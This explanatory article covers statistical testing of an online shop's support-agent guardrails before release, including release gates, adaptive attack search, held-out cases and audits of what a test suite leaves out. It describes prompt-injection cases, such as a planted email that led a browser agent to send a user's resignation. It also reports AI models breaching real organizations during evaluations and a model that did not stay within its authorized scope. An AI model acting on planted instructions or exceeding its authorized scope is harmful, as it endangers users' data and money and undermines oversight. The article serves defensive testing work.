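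The shop could instead rerun any flagged category with new tries and count it only if the result is significant again. With 20 independent categories, the chance that at least one false alarm survives both rounds is 1 − 0.9975²⁰, or 4.9%. Most categories need only one round. But a real regression also has to be detected twice, and with 80% power in each round, this happens only 64% of the time.

Kübler and colleagues combine results across categories in three ways. A pooled test adds up all the flips and works best when a change affects every category a little. A "max drop" test checks whether the largest decline exceeds what chance would produce among that many categories, and is better at finding damage confined to one. Fisher's method combines the separate p-values and falls between the two. They flag a model if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 5%, which in theory allows a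 false-alarm rate of up to 15%.

The conclusion can depend on which test is used. For one lightly compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, the pooled test gave a p-value of 21%, while the max drop test gave 1.4%. The compression may have damaged one kind of task, or the max drop result may be a false alarm. The max drop test matters more for guardrails, because pooled results can look unchanged when an agent gets slightly better at refusing rude requests but much worse at protecting addresses.

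### Attacks outside the suite

All these intervals apply only to attacks like the ones in the sample. If the shop draws 100 cases at random from a large collection of planted tickets and the agent blocks them all, the 3% bound holds for that collection but not for kinds of attack it leaves out.

Suppose that a share w of real attacks are of a new kind. The overall bypass rate is then

(1 − w) × rate for known attacks + w × rate for new attacks

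The suite estimates only the first rate, and the second could be anything from 0% to 100%. If the known attacks succeed at most 3% of the time and one attack in ten is new, the overall rate could be as high as 12.7%. The share w can also change, because attackers who learn that the old attacks fail have a reason to switch to new ones.

Repeating the same attacks more times can't solve this. A million more tries with CAISI's strongest existing attack would have produced a very narrow interval around 11%, but wouldn't have shown that a new attack would succeed 81% of the time against the same model.

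A team can put an interval around an adaptive attacker's success rate if it counts each whole search as one trial. The texts within a search aren't independent, because each builds on the results of earlier ones, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that adaptive attacks need not fit the formula for repeated tries. If 100 independent searches with the same program and budget all fail, the 3% bound applies to the next search of that kind, but not to a different program or a human attacker.

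The shop can calculate that it needs 590 tries to detect a rise from 2% to 5%, but there is no comparable formula for identifying which kinds of attack its suite is missing. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) finds no widely accepted standard for judging whether an agent's tests are sufficient, and reports that developers decide which cases to include project by project.

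## Bypass testing in the release pipeline

A release pipeline is the series of steps an edit goes through before it reaches the agent that customers use. Several of these steps have a release gate, a rule that stops the release if test results cross a threshold. The team should set this rule in advance, because the people who read the results on release day are often the people who want to ship.

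The table below shows version 2 of the support agent going through a pipeline. The thresholds suit a small shop and are not an industry standard. A bypass is "severe" if it gives an attacker another customer's data or a refund on another customer's order.

| Step | What the shop does | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Saves the full configuration | A part that nobody can rebuild from the record |
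| Compare | Lists every difference from version 1 | A difference that nobody can explain |
| Short fixed suite | Replays 60 attack tries and some ordinary tickets after every edit | A severe bypass, or an ordinary task that no longer works |
| Full suite and adaptive search | Tests each kind of harm at length | A severe bypass, or more than 5 late refunds in 250 tries |
| Human testers | Invites two outsiders to attack the new tools for a week | An unresolved finding about email or refunds |
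| Limited release | Serves 5% of customers for a week | A severe bypass, or more than 3% of ordinary refunds wrongly refused |
| Full release | Monitors the agent and reruns the short suite daily | The same limits, which now trigger a rollback |

### From an edit to a release candidate

The record for version 2 covers every part of its configuration. Such records often have gaps, which a second engineer can look for by rebuilding the agent from the record. Suppose the rebuilt agent can't issue refunds because somebody granted the original agent that permission by hand on the payment service's website. The permission therefore appears in no file, and a later change to it would have left no trace either.

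Comparing the two versions shows the expected changes, which are the shorter prompt and the two new tools. The comparison also shows that the email tool's supplier has added an optional attachments field since the developers first connected the tool. The shop didn't request the field, and the test suite has no cases for attachments, so the release waits until somebody writes them or removes the field.

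An outside supplier can also change a tool after the release. The agent's application can compare the tool list with the stored one whenever it connects. If a tool's definition has changed, the application can switch that tool off until the short suite passes. The shop might lose email for an hour, which is tolerable because the agent can still reply in the chat. This comparison misses new code behind an unchanged definition, so the shop also needs scheduled tests. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming* recommends automated scans on every deployment and at regular intervals for this kind of drift. Even daily tests can miss a change. The tampered version of Cline was available for about eight hours, so a daily test at a random time would have had a one-in-three chance of running during that time.

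The short suite should start with the tests that take the least time and compute. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes replacing the model with scripted responses, which makes tests of the surrounding code repeatable. The shop can script a refund request on another customer's order and confirm within seconds, without calling a model, that the ownership check rejects it.

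The pipeline next runs the 60 tries with the real model. Even if all 60 fail to get past the guardrail, the true bypass rate could still be almost 5%, so this suite detects guardrails that an edit has broken but not ones it has only slightly weakened. Version 2 fails this suite. In one stored case, a stranger poses as a customer. Version 1 blocked this attack every time, but it succeeds in most runs against version 2 because the editor cut the line that told the agent to ask for an order number and postcode. The developers restore the line and start again.

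### Adaptive search and human testers

Adaptive search is worth its cost when tools, permissions or safety text change, and version 2 changes both tools and safety text. The shop runs 100 separate searches for each of the two severe harms and allows 50 tries per search. Those 10,000 runs would cost $300 at three cents each or $50,000 at $5 each. The higher price would be too expensive for a change as small as a corrected typo.

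Model developers run this kind of search on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write planted instructions for the agent in OpenAI's web browser. The attacker can try a draft in a simulator, which returns the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the draft several times before committing to it. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that did not appear in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports, but gives no success rates.

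*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a set of adaptive attacks that runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Including past versions is a good idea for any team. If an improved attacker beats the new version more often than last month's attacker beat the old one, the team needs to run the improved attacker on the old version to find out whether the agent got worse or the attacker got better.

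In Google's tests, an attack succeeds if the model generates a function call that contains the user's private data in the right format. The attacker develops its text on invented data and conversations and is scored on ones it has not seen. The tests target the model directly, without the additional guardrails in Google's products, so they measure only the model's own resistance. Shi and colleagues found that models with better instruction following are sometimes easier to attack, which is a reason to rerun the search for attacks after a model upgrade, even if every quality score has improved.

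The shop's search finds a ticket that gets the agent to email order details to a stranger. This is a severe bypass, so the release stops. The developers change the email tool's code so that the tool sends email only to the address on the customer's account. This change creates a new configuration, and the dependency map determines which tests to repeat.

Human testers are expensive, so the shop reserves them for new actions that could do serious damage, such as sending email and issuing refunds. They should try every route to those actions, because a check on one route may be missing from another. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects with at least 100 stars on GitHub. In 123 of them, they found that an action checked in one mode might be reachable through another, such as an automatic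 mode. These cases warrant review but are not confirmed flaws.

The shop's testers find one such route, a nightly job that closes old tickets with the same agent but skips the input classifier. They also get two refunds on one order by opening two tickets. The second refund exposes a policy gap rather than a bypass, but the gate covers any unresolved finding about refunds.

### Zero-tolerance and statistical gates

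One severe bypass should stop the release even if nobody can reproduce it, because an attacker can keep trying until it happens again. A person should still confirm the bypass by checking the outbox or payment records.

A zero-tolerance gate has to specify the number of tries, because a team in a hurry could otherwise pass it by testing less. An agent with a true bypass rate of 1% has a 74% chance of passing if the team makes 30 tries and a 5% chance if it makes 300.

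The shop can tolerate a few bypasses of the thirty-day limit on refunds, which depends on the prompt, because a late refund costs little and harms no other customer. Version 1 couldn't issue refunds, so there is no earlier bypass rate to compare with, and the gate has to be an absolute limit. The shop requires the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval for the bypass rate to stay below 5%, which allows at most five bypasses in 250 tries.

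| True rate of late refunds | Chance that version 2 passes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 96% |
| 2% | 62% |
| 5% | 1% |

The gate will almost certainly stop an agent at the 5% limit, but it will also stop one with a 2% bypass rate more than a third of the time. The shop can reduce these unnecessary stops by including more tries in the suite. It should not rerun a failed suite on an unchanged agent to get a pass, because five runs would give an agent at the limit about a 6% chance of passing at least once, instead of 1%.

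Some releases that fail a gate will still have a good reason to go ahead. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends separating the people who develop a feature from those who independently challenge the evidence for its safety. It also recommends deciding in advance whether a given result blocks the release, prompts a further review or starts an incident response. At the shop, developers can request an exception, but the head of security and the manager responsible for refund losses must both sign it. The exception names the failed test, the temporary extra protection and an end date. For example, if late refunds exceed the limit, the exception could require staff to approve each one for a month.

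An exception for a severe bypass should never leave the dangerous action available. The shop can release version 2 without the email tool and add the tool later. This changes the configuration, but it requires much less new testing than a repaired email tool would.

Internal tests have stopped at least one major release. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Those tests concerned the model's own conduct, not how easily an outsider could bypass its guardrails.

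### Safe test environments

A bypass test tries to make an agent do damage, so it has to run where the agent can't cause real harm. The shop needs a copy of its payment service that moves no money, a mail server that delivers nothing, and made-up customer records. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* suggests using fictitious names and record numbers in realistic formats, which makes leaks easy to detect automatically.

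Huo and colleagues recommend testing the whole agent in an environment as close to production as possible. This makes the results more relevant, but a close copy can include working passwords and open connections to real systems. The test environment's credentials should have the same rights as the live ones but work only on the copied services. Before each run, a script should try to reach an outside address and a real customer record, and cancel the run if either attempt succeeds.

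On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A malicious package that Mythos 5 put on PyPI, a public library of Python software, ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). A support agent is unlikely to do anything this elaborate, but one wrong setting could still make it email a real customer during a test.

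### Limited release, monitoring and rollback

Before version 2 handles any real refund, the shop can run it in shadow mode, where it receives real tickets and the application records its tool calls without carrying them out. The regulated-software framework recommends this for high-risk uses, followed by a limited release with stopping rules set in advance. Shadow mode is less informative for agents, because if the application never carries out the first action, nobody sees what the agent would have done next.

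A limited release is better at revealing over-blocking than bypasses. Suppose the shop receives 2,000 tickets a day and one in 1,000 contains an attack. With 5% of the traffic, version 2 handles 700 tickets in a week and has a 50% chance of receiving no attacks, so a week without incidents is weak evidence that its guardrails work. The limited release improves security mainly by exposing fewer customers if something goes wrong, and a daily cap on total refunds would limit the loss further.

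The shop should assign customers, not individual tickets, to the new version. If it assigned tickets at random, a customer who opened 20 would have a 64% chance of reaching the new version at least once.

Monitoring has to cover blocked calls too. If the ownership check starts rejecting twice as many refunds as before, someone may be attacking the agent, or the prompt edit may have made the agent attempt more refunds that the check forbids. In *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*, Zang, an engineer at the AI testing software company Promptfoo, recommends alerts for repeated blocked calls, sudden increases in tool use and unusual destinations. Huo and colleagues also recommend watching for unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated failed steps, giving users a way to report problems, and having people who know the business regularly check sample runs.

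When monitoring confirms a severe bypass, the quickest response is to switch off the tool involved. Zang suggests switching the agent to a mode without tools and replacing any affected tool's credentials. The shop can then roll back to version 1 if the record is complete and someone has practiced the procedure. If an outside tool has changed in the meantime, the restored agent is a new combination and needs at least the short suite. A rollback also can't reverse actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email or issuing a refund.

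Each confirmed bypass then becomes a stored case, with the text that caused it, the starting state of the order system and a check for the forbidden act. The developers should confirm that the case still reproduces the bypass on the faulty version before using it to test the repair, because a case that doesn't would make any repair look good.

Applying lessons from incidents can also introduce new weaknesses. In their checklist, Huo and colleagues advise teams to update the agent's prompt, memory or tools with what they learn from past runs, then confirm that the agent does better on similar tasks. Teams should also run the bypass tests after each such update, as with any other configuration change, because an update that improves task performance can still weaken the guardrails.

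### How suites decay

A test suite may become easier to pass over time because developers fix the cases they can see, and sometimes little else. For example, if a stored attack mentions a lost parcel, a new prompt line about lost parcels may block it without fixing the underlying weakness. OpenAI trains its browser agent on the attacks that its automated attacker finds. This is a sensible way to strengthen the agent, but OpenAI can't then use those attacks to measure how well the agent resists attacks it hasn't seen.

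Attacks also become outdated even if the shop does nothing. If model providers train on well-known attacks, as He and colleagues suspect, scores on an old suite can improve after every upgrade while real attackers switch to other attacks. New tools also leave gaps in coverage. Version 1's suite could cover at most six of version 2's twelve combinations of entry points and tools.

The shop can detect overfitting with held-out cases, which the developers never see. Suppose that 20 of 200 visible attacks and 20 of 200 held-out attacks succeed before a repair, and that 2 visible attacks and 16 held-out ones succeed afterwards. The repair has done little against the held-out attacks, whose bypass rate fell only from 10% to 8%. The shop would have missed this if it had tested only the visible attacks, where the rate fell from 10% to 1%.

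Comparing results on visible and held-out attacks works only if close variants of an attack are in the same set. If the variants of one template are split between the sets, a repair for the visible ones will also block the held-out ones, and the comparison will not show that the repair is too narrow. The held-out set also becomes less useful each time a failure on it leads to a repair, because the developers learn something about its contents. The security team therefore has to move some of its cases into the visible suite and replace them.

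Rotation makes releases harder to compare, because a change in the attack success rate may come from the new cases rather than the new version. The shop can solve this by also running each new batch on the old version. It should keep running retired attacks that no longer work, since they take few resources to run and may succeed again after a prompt edit, but it should report their results separately. If 10 of 100 current attacks succeed and the shop adds 100 obsolete ones that all fail, the rate drops from 10% to 5% although the agent is no safer.

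### Auditing what a suite leaves out

*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how much three published safety benchmarks leave out. In their method, SafeAudit, a language model reads each benchmark case and writes a short rule that would prevent the failure. They then reduce these rules to a compact set that still covers the benchmark.

Another step generates new cases. A language model lists realistic sequences of tool calls and ways that each could go wrong, then writes user requests that could lead to them, varying the user's role and how much the user leaves to the agent. The researchers add the benchmark's rules to the agent's system prompt one at a time and discard each new case that the agent now handles safely. What remains gives the uncovered rate:

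uncovered rate = cases still unsafe after all the rules / all generated cases

The main experiment tested agents running on GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B in 12 environments, four from each of three benchmarks, with a budget of 500 generated cases, apparently for each environment. The paper concludes that existing benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe behavior uncovered, but the uncovered rate ranged from 5.6% to 78.0% and exceeded 20% in 19 of the 36 combinations of model and environment. For the AgentHarm benchmark, it was below 20% in all 12 combinations.

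Chen and colleagues also tested five stronger models in five environments from another of the benchmarks. Uncovered rates were between 6.6% and 13.4% for GPT-5 and between 27.8% and 46.4% for Qwen3-32B. The models had the same rules and environments, so the measure can't reflect only gaps in the benchmark. A case stays unsafe if no rule covers it or if the model doesn't follow a rule that does. They attribute GPT-5's low rates partly to its ability to apply the rules to new situations.

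Generating cases from sequences of tool calls, as SafeAudit does, usually worked better than asking a model directly for unsafe scenarios or using an adapted version of an earlier method. SafeAudit had the highest uncovered rate in 31 of the 36 combinations. In one of its cases, an agent replied to the correct email thread about an invoice but took the payment link from a different, possibly malicious thread. A support agent could similarly mix up details from two orders.

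The generated scenarios involve well-meaning or unclear users rather than attackers, so most of the failures would count as agent errors, not bypasses. The shop could adapt the approach by generating scenarios with dishonest customers and planted tickets. A simpler audit would list the twelve combinations of entry points and tools and count the stored cases for each. This can't reveal a missing kind of attack, but it would show that nobody had tested refunds through delivery notes.

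### Advice, legal duties and reported practice

Published guidance supports most of this pipeline but leaves hard decisions, such as setting thresholds, to the team. AWS recommends regular exercises with human testers in addition to automated scans, and tracking every finding until it is fixed. Its guidance sets no thresholds and points readers to several AWS products. The regulated-software framework calls for thresholds but doesn't propose any. Qi and colleagues compare their survey with seven earlier ones on trustworthy AI, language models and agents, and find that none of the seven has release gating as a main focus.

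Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The shop's changes probably wouldn't require a new assessment, because the high-risk list includes hiring and credit scoring but not an ordinary support agent that issues refunds.

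By contrast, an agent that screened job applicants would be a high-risk system, which the Act requires to resist attempts to exploit its weaknesses. An unplanned new tool that made planted instructions more effective could therefore count as a substantial modification. The Act doesn't mention bypass suites, but a provider probably couldn't tell whether a tool had this effect without testing it. An amendment has moved the start of the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

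Few open-source projects appear to do this kind of testing. Dai and colleagues found conventional software tests in 137 of the 157 projects they studied (87.3%) and tests related to security or safety in 95 (60.5%). Only 8 (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks. The researchers looked only at the repositories, so they would have missed private tests, and they did not check whether the tests they found were effective. Huo and colleagues cite a study that counted individual tests instead of projects and found that 7% to 8% covered qualities such as security, performance and resilience.

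The available tools may explain part of this gap. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) assesses PyRIT, an open-source Microsoft toolkit that sends attacks to a model and scores the replies. The Alliance, an industry body, gave PyRIT its own ratings of 90% for potential in automated pipelines but only 40% for validating whole agents. PyRIT can't observe tool calls without extra software, so a gate that relied on it alone would miss any bypass that doesn't show in the reply.

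Vendors have examples of tests catching regressions. Zang reports that one customer's resistance to prompt injection fell from 94% to 71% in Promptfoo's tests after the customer upgraded from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. About 40 tries per version would usually be enough to detect a drop that large. But the figure comes from a company that sells such testing, Zang gives no sample size, and the customer changed the model, not a prompt or tool.

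Finding a regression before release should prevent some incidents, but nobody seems to have independently measured how many. OpenAI describes attacks that its automated attacker found and the repairs that followed, but does not give incident rates from before and after. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* reports faster diagnosis of faults and broader test coverage in its case studies, but acknowledges that a large quantitative comparison of development with and without such testing would be stronger evidence. Counting incidents could mislead, because a team that starts monitoring its agent will discover bypasses it previously missed. A fair study would have to monitor two groups of agents equally closely and give only one of them the additional tests.
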